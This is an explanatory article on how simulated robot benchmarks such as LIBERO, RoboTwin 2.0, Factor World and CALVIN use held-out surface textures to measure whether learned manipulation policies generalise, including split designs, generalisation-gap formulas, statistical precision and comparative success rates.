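# Held-Out Visual Textures as a Test of Generalisation in Simulated Robot Benchmarks

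## Robot policies, simulators and textures

Held-out visual textures are surface images, colours and materials that the designers of a simulated robot benchmark keep out of the robot's training data and use for testing. For example, a simulated arm might learn to put a bowl in a drawer in a scene with a plain wooden table, then be tested on the same task with a blue tiled table. Researchers compare its success rates on the two tables and treat the drop as a measure of how well its skill generalises beyond the training scenes. The test is used in robot learning, the part of robotics in which engineers fit a robot's control program to data instead of writing its rules by hand.

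### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the program that controls a robot by turning observations into actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), writes it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of the actions A given the observation o at time t. The observation consists of images from one or more cameras, readings from the robot's joints and gripper, and often a written instruction. The actions are usually a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the sequence, the cameras take new images, and the policy produces the next sequence.

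Most policies for robot arms learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer records the camera images and the person's command at every step. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded command. This method is called behavioural cloning. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023), a much-used benchmark, supplies 50 demonstrations of each task, recorded by human experts with a 3D mouse. In simulation, a script can replace the person. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee et al., 2023) used simulated demonstrations made by scripts that compute the right movement from the objects' positions.

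Behavioural cloning trains a policy only to match the recorded commands. If the table is the same brown in all 50 demonstrations, a policy that steers partly by the table's colour can match them as well as one that steers only by the bowl. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) write in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* that policies often pick up such accidental cues, including table texture and lighting, and fail badly when the cues change.

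The other route is reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a reward for good outcomes, and is trained to make the rewarded actions more likely. For a task like the bowl and the drawer, the natural reward depends only on whether the robot succeeds. An untrained policy almost never succeeds by luck, so it gets almost no reward to learn from, which is why Liu and colleagues chose imitation. Engineers now also use reinforcement learning as a second stage, on policies that have already learned by imitation. RECAP, a method that Kadam and Parsa describe, trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections together. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks.

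Many current policies start from a model already trained on other data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a model trained on images and text from the internet, which engineers then train further to output robot actions. Google introduced the term with its RT-2 model in 2023. A world-action model (WAM) learns to predict future video as well as actions, and usually starts as a video generator. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), takes in images, an instruction and the robot's state, and produces the next video frames and actions together. Real camera images then replace the predicted frames, which keeps errors from accumulating. Some WAMs predict video only during training; *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes one, Fast-WAM, which outputs only actions at test time. Both kinds of model have usually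 been trained on images of a great many surfaces before their first robot demonstration.

### How a simulated benchmark scores a policy

A simulated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in virtual scenes, with a rule for deciding whether the robot has done each one. VLA papers report LIBERO most often, according to Kadam and Parsa. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot should learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones, but researchers now use it as a general benchmark for comparing policies. It has 130 tasks in four suites. Three suites have ten tasks each and vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goal, respectively. The fourth has 100 mixed tasks, ten of them long.

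A short text file sets up the scene for each task. In one example, the robot has to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it. The bowl can start anywhere in a square about five centimetres on a side, the plate in a second square the same size, and the cabinet in a square two centimetres on a side. The file fixes the direction each of them faces. It also contains the success check, which requires the drawer to be open and the bowl to be in it. The simulation stops as soon as both conditions hold.

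An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's performance on a task as the probability that the success check is true at some point within a time limit. Evaluators estimate this probability by running a number of episodes and reporting the fraction that succeed, called the success rate. Liu and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task, each of at most 600 steps. Later papers often run 50 per task. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on a new VLA method, reports a success rate for each of four ten-task suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and their average, which is based on 2,000 episodes.

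The tests in LIBERO differ very little from the training. Zhou and colleagues break a task down into its instruction, its visual setting (background, textures and lighting), its objects, their starting positions and its success check. In standard LIBERO, only the starting positions change between training and testing, and they shift only slightly. LIBERO-Object varies the objects from one task to the next, but the training data contains demonstrations of every one of those tasks, so the suite's name can mislead. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Afford-VLA*, describe the standard protocol as largely fixed in appearance, object layout, camera and robot starting pose. Chapin and colleagues report their LIBERO scores purely as results on the training distribution.

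Current models score close to 100% on the benchmark. Kadam and Parsa list scores of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for Qwen-VLA and 98.6% for SimVLA, which used no robot data beyond the benchmark's own demonstrations. Such scores are good evidence that a policy can do its tasks in the scenes where it learned them, but hardly any evidence of whether it could do them on a different table.

### How a renderer puts a texture on a surface

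A robot simulator has a physics engine, which computes how things move, touch and slide, and a renderer, which draws the virtual camera images that the policy receives. A texture is the image, colour or material that the renderer applies to the surface of a table, wall or other object.

LIBERO runs on a toolkit called Robosuite, which uses the MuJoCo simulator. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the manual for its scene files, explains how to define a surface's appearance. A texture entry holds an image. A material entry names that texture and adds properties such as shininess. The entry for a shape, such as a tabletop, names the material. A programmer can therefore change the tabletop from oak to tile by changing one name.

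The renderer then maps points in the flat image to points on the solid object. MuJoCo's default method, "shrink-wrapping", surrounds the object with an imaginary cube that has the image on all six faces. It draws a ray from the centre of the object through each visible point and takes the colour where the ray meets the cube. For wood grain, one image repeated on every face is enough. Objects with a complicated surface can instead carry texture coordinates, pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that tie each corner of the surface to a point in the image. On a flat plane, the renderer projects the image straight down. The image may come from a file, or the software can generate a checkerboard, a gradient or a plain colour. Because a plain colour can be a texture, changing an object's colour also counts as changing its texture.

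Lighting, shape and camera position also affect the final image, and their effects can be hard to distinguish there. A pale table under a dim lamp can produce the same pixels as a dark table under a bright one. The scene file specifies each factor separately. For example, *scene.xml*, a MuJoCo example distributed with Debian Linux, defines carpet, sponge and marble materials in one block. Another block contains two lamps, each with its own direction and brightness, and a capsule with a size, a position and the marble material. Changing the capsule's material from marble to carpet in the file makes it look like carpet while its size, position and lighting stay the same.

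### Changing texture and nothing else

The swap does not change the physics, because a material in these files describes only appearance. NVIDIA's *MJCFMaterial*, a reference page for its Isaac Sim simulator, defines a material by its colour, texture mapping and response to light, and even its "roughness" value is visual. MuJoCo assigns friction to the shape, so a tabletop that changes from looking like oak to looking like ice stays just as slippery as before.

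*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change as visual if it alters the images the robot receives at the start of the task, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. The table below applies this scheme to some common changes and adds where a MuJoCo scene file sets each one.

| Change | Where the scene file sets it | Alters the image? | Alters the correct actions? |
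|---|---|---|---|
| Surface texture | Texture and material | Yes | No |
| Lighting | Light | Yes | No |
| Camera position | Camera | Yes | No |
| Object shape or size | Shape | Yes | Yes |
| Table height | Position of the shape | Yes | Yes |
| Surface friction | Shape | No | Yes |

The last column is easy to verify for texture. The scripted demonstrators of Xie and colleagues compute their movements from object positions and never use the image, so they would make the same movements whatever the table's texture. Those movements may still be harder to infer from the image, as when a green block lies on a green cloth, but if a policy fails on a new texture, the cause is not a change in the physical task.

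In a real laboratory, researchers can only roughly change one factor while holding the others fixed. For their physical robot, Xie and colleagues changed the look of the work surface by covering a cabinet top with patterned paper, and changed the lighting with bright lamps and coloured filters. Each paper has its own friction and sheen, so changing the pattern also changes some of the physics. Nobody can put a can back in exactly the same spot for every trial, so the team also moved the objects at random in its simulated trials. They also note that when a policy did worse in a new kitchen in earlier work on real robots, the cause might have been the look of the countertop or its height. In a simulator, an experimenter can change either one while holding the other fixed.

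### Distributions, factors and the generalisation gap

A factor of variation is a property of a scene, such as table texture, lighting or camera position, that an experimenter can change without changing the others. Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a simulated benchmark with 19 tasks and 11 such factors.

The training distribution is the range of scenes that the training data comes from, together with how often each occurs. Suppose a program generates demonstrations that always use an oak table and place a bowl at a random spot in a five-centimetre square. The training distribution then covers every spot in the square but only the oak table. A test scene is out of distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce it. In this example, a bowl half a metre away or a tiled table would be out of distribution. Gao and colleagues note that roboticists often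 take generalisation to mean performance on a task outside the training distribution.

The program could also draw a new table texture for each demonstration from a collection of a thousand. This is a form of domain randomisation, which varies textures, lighting and other properties at random during training so that the policy does not depend on them. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, has domain randomisation built in. According to Kadam and Parsa, it varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of the instruction. Randomisation widens the training distribution, so when the training data includes a thousand textures, it is less clear that a new one is out of distribution.

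To put a number on the effect of one factor, Xie and colleagues use the generalisation gap:

gap for factor F = P_T − P_F

P_T is the success rate in training conditions, and P_F is the success rate when factor F takes new values and everything else stays as in training. Factor World samples 100 new values of F, which gives 100 test environments, and averages the success rate over them.

In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 180 of 200 episodes under training conditions, so P_T is 0.90. With new table textures it succeeds in 130 of 200, so P_F is 0.65 and the gap is 0.25. With new lighting it succeeds in 172 of 200, so P_F is 0.86 and the gap is 0.04. The texture gap has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lighting gap could be.

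Suppose a second policy succeeds in 50% of its episodes in training conditions and in 40% with the new table textures. Its gap is 0.10, less than half that of the first policy, although it does worse on both kinds of table. A policy can have a small gap because it copes with change or because its success rate was low to begin with, and readers need both success rates to tell which.

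## How benchmarks divide textures between training and test

Benchmarks differ a good deal in their rules about which surfaces the policy may see in training. Some show the policy a single table and then test it on thousands of others. Others divide a pool of images into a training set and a test set, and a few draw textures at random throughout and hold none out for testing. The resulting success rates look alike, so a reader needs to know which rule produced each score before comparing them.

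### Building a split

Factor World, the benchmark from Xie and colleagues, divides its 162 texture images equally, with 81 for training and 81 for evaluation. It also divides the objects that serve as clutter, with 100 for training and 70 for evaluation. Some surfaces get a plain colour instead of an image, and these colours come from a single range of red, green and blue values for both training and evaluation. A test colour will almost never match a training colour exactly, but it can come very close.

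The designer then has to choose which surfaces change. Factor World can give new textures to the table, the floor and the objects, and it counts table texture and object texture as separate factors. These test different things, because a policy can ignore the pattern on a table and still complete the task, but it has to find the object it is meant to pick up, whatever that object looks like.

Everything in the scene except the textures and starting positions should stay as it was in training. Starting positions vary because 100 episodes from the same position would reveal little about the policy. Evaluators usually draw them at random from the same range in both conditions. A stricter method is to reuse the random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its scenes, so that every policy starts from the same set of positions. *PerturBot* (2026), a paper on a training method for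 vision-language-action models (VLAs), compares all its methods on the same seeds, with the same demonstrations and number of trials.

The choice of which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to test can also undermine the split between training and test textures. *PriorVLA* (2026), which presents another VLA training method, follows a standard procedure on LIBERO, evaluating a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps from step 20,000 onwards and reporting the best result. On RoboTwin it tests only the final checkpoint. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the reported number a little. If the scores come from test textures, this selection also tunes the policy to those textures, even though no images of them were in the training data.

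Finally, the evaluator runs the episodes and reports one score for seen textures and one for unseen. Hugging Face's *RoboTwin 2.0*, a guide to running that benchmark, lists separate reporting as a requirement for the public leaderboard. Many papers also report the average of the two scores, which is much less informative. A policy that scores 80% on seen textures and 40% on unseen ones has the same average as a policy that scores 60% on both.

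### One look in training, many in testing

In the most common design today, the policy trains in scenes of one fixed appearance, and any other texture counts as new. In *RoboTwin 2.0*'s clean-to-random protocol, for example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 50 demonstrations of each task in clean scenes, then tested them on 100 episodes per task in clean scenes (Easy) and 100 in randomised scenes (Hard). Other papers call these settings Clean and Random.

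LIBERO-Plus similarly tests policies trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes, with no further training. *SeGo-WAM* (2026), a paper on a new WAM, used 10,030 of these trials, spread over seven kinds of change. Background texture is only one of the seven, so a policy's overall LIBERO-Plus score depends mostly on how it performs under other changes, such as a moved camera. The score for the background texture category is the relevant one for judging how well a policy handles new textures.

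This design needs no division of the texture pool, since the training scenes use none of it. But "randomised" often means much more than new textures. RoboTwin's Hard setting also changes the lighting, clutter and table height, so the drop from Easy to Hard is not a texture gap in the sense of the formula above. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on RoboTwin's fixed background and, in their main test, changed only the textures of the table and the wall. They tested lighting and clutter separately, so a drop in the main test can be attributed to texture with much more confidence.

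Papers also use the word "background" differently. Ding and colleagues use it for the surfaces of the table and wall. In the physical robot tests of *PriorVLA*, the researchers changed the "background" by adding distracting objects to the scene, and they combined this with three other changes in every trial. They acknowledge that such a test cannot separate the effects of the four changes.

### Two sets from one pool

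Factor World splits its texture images into 81 for training and 81 for testing, all from the same source. The policy can train on many textures, so a low score means that this variety did not prepare it for new ones. Under the clean-to-random protocol, the policy trains with only one table, so a low score shows only that one table was not enough.

The way a designer divides the pool affects how new the test textures are. *LanGWM* (2023) and *ReCoRe* (2023) used the same split of iGibson 1.0, a simulator of home interiors. The split holds back 49 textures from 22 categories of material, including five woods, three carpets, two marbles and one diamond-plate metal, and leaves all the others available for training. *ReCoRe* notes that the training and test textures look markedly different. Even so, a policy tested on a new wood has already trained on other woods. Holding back every wood in the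 library would have made a harder test from the same images.

Some benchmarks deliberately let the training and test sets overlap. CLIPort, a 2021 system by Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, has tasks such as putting blocks of one colour into bowls of another. The training colours include yellow, brown, grey and cyan, and the test colours include orange, purple, pink and white, but red, green and blue are in both sets, so an "unseen" episode can include familiar colours. The instructions also name the colours, so the policy has to connect a word like "purple" to what the camera shows. A policy that ignored colour would cope well with a new tablecloth but would fail CLIPort's test.

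VLABench, a benchmark for language-guided manipulation first released in 2024, has a separate evaluation track for unseen textures, which changes the appearance of the table and background. Other tracks cover unfamiliar objects and instructions, so users can measure performance on new textures separately.

### A whole scene held out

CALVIN, a 2022 benchmark by Mees and colleagues, holds out a complete environment. It has four environments, labelled A to D, each with a robot arm at a desk that has a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch. In the hardest of its standard splits, the policy trains on data from A, B and C and is tested in D.

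The desk in D has a new texture, but the drawer, door, button and switch are also in new places. The robot has to reach to a different place to open the drawer, so the correct actions change along with the image. If a policy does badly in D, the score alone doesn't show whether the new texture caused the failure or the policy had learned where the handle usually is and reached for the wrong spot.

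The iGibson split has the same complication, because it holds out scenes as well as textures. Twelve scenes are for training and three are for testing, and the test scenes come from two buildings, Ihlen and Rs, that do not appear in training. This makes the test closer to what a robot would face in an unfamiliar home, where the floor plan and the carpet are both new, but it also makes the result hard to attribute to the textures.

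### Random textures without a split

RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, includes demonstrations with randomised backgrounds. Ding and colleagues trained on 9,126 of them, covering 18 short tasks, and also tested under randomised backgrounds. They note that there is no strict division between seen and unseen backgrounds. A test episode may show a surface that appeared in training or a new one, and no record is kept of which.

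Such a test measures whether a policy can perform across the whole range of kitchens it trained on, which a test in a single kitchen cannot do. But it yields only one success rate per policy, with no separate score on seen textures to compare it with, so it cannot measure a generalisation gap for texture. A high score could come from a policy that can handle any surface or from one that saw most of these surfaces in training.

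The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Textures in training | Textures in testing | Examples | What a low test score may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed look | One default set | Many others | RoboTwin clean-to-random, LIBERO-Plus | Any departure from the default look |
| Divided pool | One part of the pool | The other part | Factor World, iGibson | Training variety that did not carry over |
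| Held-out scene | Those of the training scenes | Those of a new scene | CALVIN, iGibson | New textures, new layout or both |
| No division | Random draws | Random draws, with possible repeats | RoboCasa | Weak performance in general |

### RoboTwin 2.0 in full

RoboTwin 2.0 appears in a large share of recent papers, can be used for two of these designs, and has one of the largest texture libraries. Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 written descriptions of surfaces from the web and from a language model. They then used Stable Diffusion v2, a text-to-image model, to generate 20 images from each description. People helped filter out the poor images, which left 11,000 of the original 20,000.

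When randomisation is on, the simulator applies images from this library to the tabletop and the background. It also scatters irrelevant objects on the table from a collection of 731 objects in 147 categories, leaving out any that look like the objects in the task so that the instruction stays unambiguous. It varies the colour, type, brightness and position of the lights within physically plausible limits. RoboTwin's *Configuration Tutorial* gives the standard values for these settings, and *PriorVLA* compares them for the Easy and Hard modes. The last column of the table below shows whether each change alters only the image or also the correct actions.

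| Setting | Easy | Hard | Alters the correct actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and background textures | Default | Random | No |
| Share of scenes with the default background | 100% | 2% | No |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | None | Yes | Sometimes, if they are in the way |
| Change in table height | None | Up to 3 cm | Yes |
| Lighting | Default | Random | No |
| Share of scenes with extreme lighting | 0% | 2% | No |
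| Robot and cameras | Standard | The same | No |

A 3 cm difference in table height can cause a gripper to close too high and miss a small block completely. So a policy unaffected by texture could still succeed less often on Hard than on Easy.

Papers describe the Hard setting differently. *VLA-Δ* (2026), which presents a VLA that learns how actions change the physical scene, also lists object instances, starting positions and instruction wording among the things that vary. *One from Infinity* (2026), which builds a policy on a pretrained video model, uses unfamiliar wordings in both settings, so wording could not contribute to the difference between them.

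A policy can score one or two per cent in the Hard setting and still fail completely on new textures, because about 2% of Hard episodes use the familiar default background. For example, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with the default background, always fails with any other, and is unaffected by the clutter or lighting would score 1.6% (0.02 × 80%).

Users of the benchmark choose between two sets of training data. Under the clean-to-random protocol, the policy trains on 50 clean demonstrations per task, or 2,500 over all 50 tasks. *SeGo-WAM* used 2,450 of these for training and set aside 50 to monitor training. The full-data protocol adds 500 randomised demonstrations per task, which makes 550 per task and 27,500 in all, the number *VLA-Δ* gives for its training data. As *SeGo-WAM* points out, the two protocols differ only in the training data, so the test episodes are the same.

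The full data needs a texture split because it has 25,000 randomised demonstrations and only 11,000 textures. If the simulator drew tabletops evenly from the whole library, about 90% of the textures would appear in training at least once, and few textures in the test would be new. RoboTwin's code prevents this by keeping the images in two folders, using "seen" to generate demonstrations and "unseen" to evaluate policies. RoboTwin's tutorial describes a switch that turns random textures on or off, but no setting for the split. It also doesn't explain how the designers assigned images to the folders, so it is unclear whether images generated from the same description can be in both.

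Using separate random seeds for training and test prevents repeated layouts but not repeated textures, because two different seeds can pick the same image for the table. *One from Infinity* starts its demonstration seeds at 0 and its test seeds at 4,300,000, so no test scene can be a copy of a training scene. Repeated textures are not a problem in that paper, since its 50 demonstrations per task appear to be the standard clean ones. In a full-data test, a reader should check for separate texture folders as well as separate seeds.

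Papers also differ in how much of the benchmark they run. *VLA-Δ* reports 100 episodes per task in each of two settings, or 10,000 across the 50 tasks, while *One from Infinity* reports 25 per task in each setting, or 2,500 in total. *PriorVLA* trains a separate model for each task and covers only 13, with 300 episodes per task in each setting, because training 50 models would take too many resources. It uses the 13 tasks in the main table of the official paper to avoid selecting tasks that suit its method. Hugging Face warns that one task, opening a laptop, breaks during normal evaluation because its success check depends on a value that only the scripted demonstrator sets. Hugging Face's command for the full benchmark omits that task, so the resulting "average over RoboTwin" covers 49 tasks. None of these choices is unreasonable, but averages over 13, 49 and 50 tasks are not strictly comparable.

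### Redrawing recorded scenes

All the tests so far require the policy to control the robot for a whole episode. It takes less compute to redraw recorded scenes with new textures and see what the policy would do. The simulator stores the positions of the robot and objects at each moment, so it can render the same moment with a different table texture.

One of two ways to score the result is to compare the policy's output with the command in the original recording. The recorded command is still valid for the redrawn image because texture does not change the correct actions. With 15 backgrounds and 6 tabletops, one recorded episode becomes 90 test episodes. These are far from independent, though, since they share the same movements and only six tabletops.

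The other way is to compare the policy with itself. Ding and colleagues took 100 states from 10 RoboTwin tasks and rendered them with five background textures. For each pair of images they calculated

D = average of d( a(O′; ε), a(O; ε) )

where O is the original observation, O′ is the same state with a new background, and a is the sequence of actions that the policy produces. Their policies generate actions from random noise, ε, so they used the same noise for both images. Otherwise the two sequences could differ by chance. The distance d is the root-mean-square difference between the two sequences, scaled to make different action dimensions comparable, over the first 24 actions. A policy that takes no notice of the background has a D of zero.

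D predicted the results of full episodes well. Ding and colleagues trained 13 versions of a policy, most of them with parts of the training images hidden in various ways. The versions with a lower D had a higher success rate on unseen backgrounds, with a correlation of −0.97. Among the eight versions that differed in the shape and colour of the hidden patches, the rank correlation was weaker, at −0.81. Someone choosing between training methods could therefore use a few hundred redrawn images to rule some out before running any episodes.

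The offline test is not a full substitute for the episodes. A policy that ignored its cameras would have a D of zero but would hardly ever pick anything up. The offline test also scores each moment separately. In an episode, a small error moves the gripper slightly off course, the next image shows the arm in a position that the demonstrations never covered, and the errors can build up. The 13 versions also all came from the same family of models, so the close relationship may not hold for a policy of a very different design.

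### How precise a score is

If a policy succeeds in a fraction p of n independent episodes, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The interval is widest when p is 50%. The table gives its range for that case and lists work that uses each number of episodes. The formula is rough for very small n, but good enough to show the scale.

| Episodes | 95% interval at 50% success | Example |
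|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% to 78% | A set of trials on the physical robot of Xie and colleagues |
| 25 | 30% to 70% | One task in one setting, *One from Infinity* |
| 30 | 32% to 68% | One task in one condition, Ding and colleagues |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | One task in one setting, official RoboTwin protocol |
| 300 | 44% to 56% | One task in one mode, *PriorVLA* |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | Ten tasks at 100 episodes each |

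A generalisation gap is less precise than either of the scores behind it, because both contain chance error. With 100 episodes per condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 14 points on either side, so a reported texture gap of 10 points on a single task could easily be noise. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many episodes. The official protocol gives 5,000 episodes per setting over 50 tasks, which reduces this chance error to between one and two points.

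That calculation treats the tasks as fixed. Ding and colleagues used bootstrapping to judge whether a result would hold for other tasks of the same kind. They repeatedly drew a random selection of tasks from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. Two of their training methods, which hid parts of the image at different stages of processing, differed by 3.6 points on RoboTwin's 50 tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.7. On RoboCasa they differed by 8.3 points, but with 18 tasks and 10 episodes of each, the interval ran from −1.7 to 18.9, which includes zero, so this larger difference might not be real.

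Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs. Training the same policy twice from different random starting values can give noticeably different results. Ding and colleagues list training each version only once as a limitation, though this is common practice because training is expensive. The results in *SeGo-WAM* also come from one model seed and one complete evaluation run.

Texture tests have a further source of error that running more episodes does not reduce. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half the textures in a library and 10% of the time on the other half, perhaps because dark patterns hide the gripper. An evaluator picks three textures at random and runs 1,000 episodes on each. The score will be about 90% if all three textures come from the easier half, 63% if two do, 37% if one does, and 10% if none do. No selection gives a score near the true average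 of 50%. Yet with 3,000 episodes, the formula above gives an interval of less than two points on either side, so the result looks extremely precise.

The standard error for textures in general has two parts:

standard error = √( s²/k + w/(k × m) )

Here k is the number of textures, m is the number of episodes on each, s² is the variance of the true success rate across textures, and w is the average variance of single episodes on a given texture. In the example, s² is 0.16 and w is 0.09. Three textures with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 23 percentage points, while 100 textures with one episode each give 5 points using a thirtieth as many episodes. Increasing m reduces only the part of the error that depends on w, so it helps little after a few episodes per texture.

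A benchmark that draws a new texture for every episode, as RoboTwin does, makes better use of its episodes than one that repeats a handful of textures. Factor World's 100 test environments are a reasonable number for the same reason. Xie and colleagues used three new table textures in their physical tests, which is understandable when someone has to cover a cabinet with patterned paper by hand, but the score mainly reflects performance on those three textures. CALVIN is the extreme case. Its standard evaluation runs 1,000 instruction chains in environment D, enough to measure performance there quite accurately. But D has only one desk, so running more episodes would not show how much the score would change on another.

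## The view that test scenes must look unlike training scenes

A policy that has learned to find a bowl can get the same score at a particular desk as one that has memorised how to move there. Running more episodes at that desk would make the score more precise but would not distinguish the policies. On this view, a benchmark supports a claim about generalisation only if its test scenes look different from its training scenes, because otherwise the two policies behave alike. *PerturBot* makes a similar argument about shortcuts in general. A policy that relies on an accidental cue and one that relies on the relevant evidence "both succeed on the demonstration distribution", so success there cannot distinguish them.

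### How a background can stand in for the task

Song, Jiang and colleagues set out the theory in 2019 in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the state of the environment, s, from the observation that the policy receives:

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

For a state s, the function f(s) gives the features that matter for the task, such as the position of a cup. These look the same in every version of the environment. The function g_θ(s) gives the irrelevant features, such as the background, whose appearance depends on the environment's version, θ. The function h combines both into one image. The physics and the reward depend only on s. Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for cases where a policy does well on the versions it trained on and worse on others, even though only θ has changed.

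This view arises because irrelevant features can predict reward. In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the clock and the scenery change as the character advances, so both correlate with progress through the level. Song and colleagues mapped which pixels affected a trained agent's output, and the map highlighted the clock and background objects.

In an invented example, a robot arm has to reach for a cup on the left or right side of a table. In all 100 training demonstrations, the cup is on the left when the table is oak and on the right when it is marble. A policy that reaches for the cup would match every demonstration, but so would one that ignores the cup and goes left for oak and right for marble.

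| Test scenes | Success of the policy that uses the cup | Success of the policy that uses the table |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and table paired as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Cup and table paired at random | 100% | 50% |
| Pairing reversed | 100% | 0% |

The difference matters if someone takes the 100% in the top row as evidence that the robot can find cups, though it would not matter for a robot used only under the training conditions.

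Training can also produce a mixture of the two policies. Let x be the cup's position, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and let z be the table's material, with −1 for oak and +1 for marble. Suppose the arm moves to

a = αx + (1 − α)z

In training, z always equals x, so the arm goes to the right place for any α. If the pairing is reversed, so that z equals −x, the arm moves to (2α − 1)x, which is on the wrong side when α is below one half. Song and colleagues studied a linear control problem of this kind, in which infinitely many policies are optimal for one background but not all of them generalise to another.

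The value of α after training depends partly on how strongly each feature appears in the image. Suppose the table's signal is c times as strong as the cup's because the table covers more pixels. In this linear case, gradient descent (the usual training method) starting from zero weights reaches the solution with the smallest weights. The table then accounts for c²/(1 + c²) of the movement, or 90% when c = 3. Neural network policies are not linear, so this figure does not carry over to them, but the example shows how a large surface could dominate a small object even when both predict the right movement equally well.

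Adding more demonstrations does not help if they all repeat the pairing. *PerturBot* expresses this in terms of information:

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

Here d is the decision, e is the relevant evidence, s is now the shortcut rather than the state, and R is the information about the decision that the shortcut duplicates. In the example, the cup's position and the table provide the same one bit about whether to go left or right, so the cup adds nothing once the table is known. If 10 of the 100 demonstrations broke the pairing, five on each side, the cup would add 0.47 bits, and a policy that used only the table would get those 10 wrong.

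*PerturBot* also tests this on a physical robot with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Increasing the number of similar pick-and-place demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised success from 30% to 48%. However, an object held near the wrist camera still diverted the arm in 66% of trials designed to provoke this, down from 74%. The shortcut here was a nearby object rather than a texture, but the same argument about repeated demonstrations applies.

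Many benchmarks use a single table, so its appearance never changes and cannot help predict the correct movement. If x is the correct target position, z is the table's appearance and z₀ is the training table's appearance, a policy that moves to x + w(z − z₀) fits the demonstrations equally well for every value of w, because z − z₀ is zero throughout training. On a new table, any nonzero w shifts every movement. A policy can therefore fail on a new texture without having learned a false rule about the old one.

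### Earlier tests in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers built visual changes into several benchmarks before this became common in robot manipulation. In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Pineau put natural videos behind Atari games. The videos came from Kinetics, which covered 400 kinds of human action. OpenAI's Procgen, from 2019, uses programs to generate levels with new layouts and artwork for 16 games. OpenAI found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

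Two benchmarks from around 2021 use simulated robots. The Distracting Control Suite, by Stone and colleagues at Google, plays videos behind the robot and can also vary colours and the camera. It splits its videos into 60 for training and 30 for testing. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, by Hansen and Wang, trains agents against one fixed background and tests them with random colours or videos. The harder of its two video tests uses 100 clips.

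Most agents in this early work were small networks trained from scratch, so their scores are a poor guide to how policies that start from large pretrained models perform. RoboTwin 2.0 now offers a similar comparison for pretrained policies.

### RoboTwin scores under two training protocols

The table below gives success rates in per cent under RoboTwin's full-data and clean-to-random protocols, which differ only in the training data. Gaps are rounded to whole points. π0.5 and GigaBrain-0.7 are VLAs, and the other systems are WAMs or closely related to them.

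| Policy | Full data: clean | Full data: randomised | Gap | Clean data only: clean | Clean data only: randomised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 91.8 | 0 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 76 |
| X-WAM | 89.8 | 90.7 | −1 | 70.0 | 25.8 | 44 |
| OpenWAM-α | 93.7 | 93.5 | 0 | 89.4 | 48.7 | 41 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 6 | 70.7 | 46.0 | 25 |
| PatchWAM | 96.0 | 96.2 | 0 | 91.6 | 66.7 | 25 |
| InternW0 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 0 | 83.2 | 68.0 | 15 |
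| GigaBrain-0.7 | – | – | – | 66.8 | 67.9 | −1 |

The figures for PatchWAM and X-WAM come from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PatchWAM. Those for OpenWAM-α come from *SeGo-WAM*, and the rest come from *PerturBot*, which reproduces them from the InternW0 paper. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports 91.2% in both settings from a separate evaluation of Fast-WAM's released full-data weights, so at least that row's full-data result is reproducible.

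The full-data columns largely rule out the possibility that randomised scenes are simply harder, for example because a patterned table makes a small object difficult to find. After training on both clean and randomised scenes, five of the six policies do about as well in randomised scenes as in clean ones, and PatchWAM succeeds in 96.2% of randomised episodes. The randomised images must therefore contain what a policy needs to do the tasks. When the same policies fail in randomised scenes after training only on clean ones, the cause is mainly what they learned.

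The scores also show how misleading a test in familiar-looking scenes can be. When both are trained on the full data, Fast-WAM beats π0.5 by 9 points in clean scenes and 15 in randomised ones. When both are trained only on clean data, Fast-WAM still leads by 7 points in clean scenes, but in randomised scenes it succeeds in 1.9% of episodes, against 46.0% for π0.5. A buyer who compared the two only in scenes like their training scenes would have chosen Fast-WAM in both cases and missed this failure.

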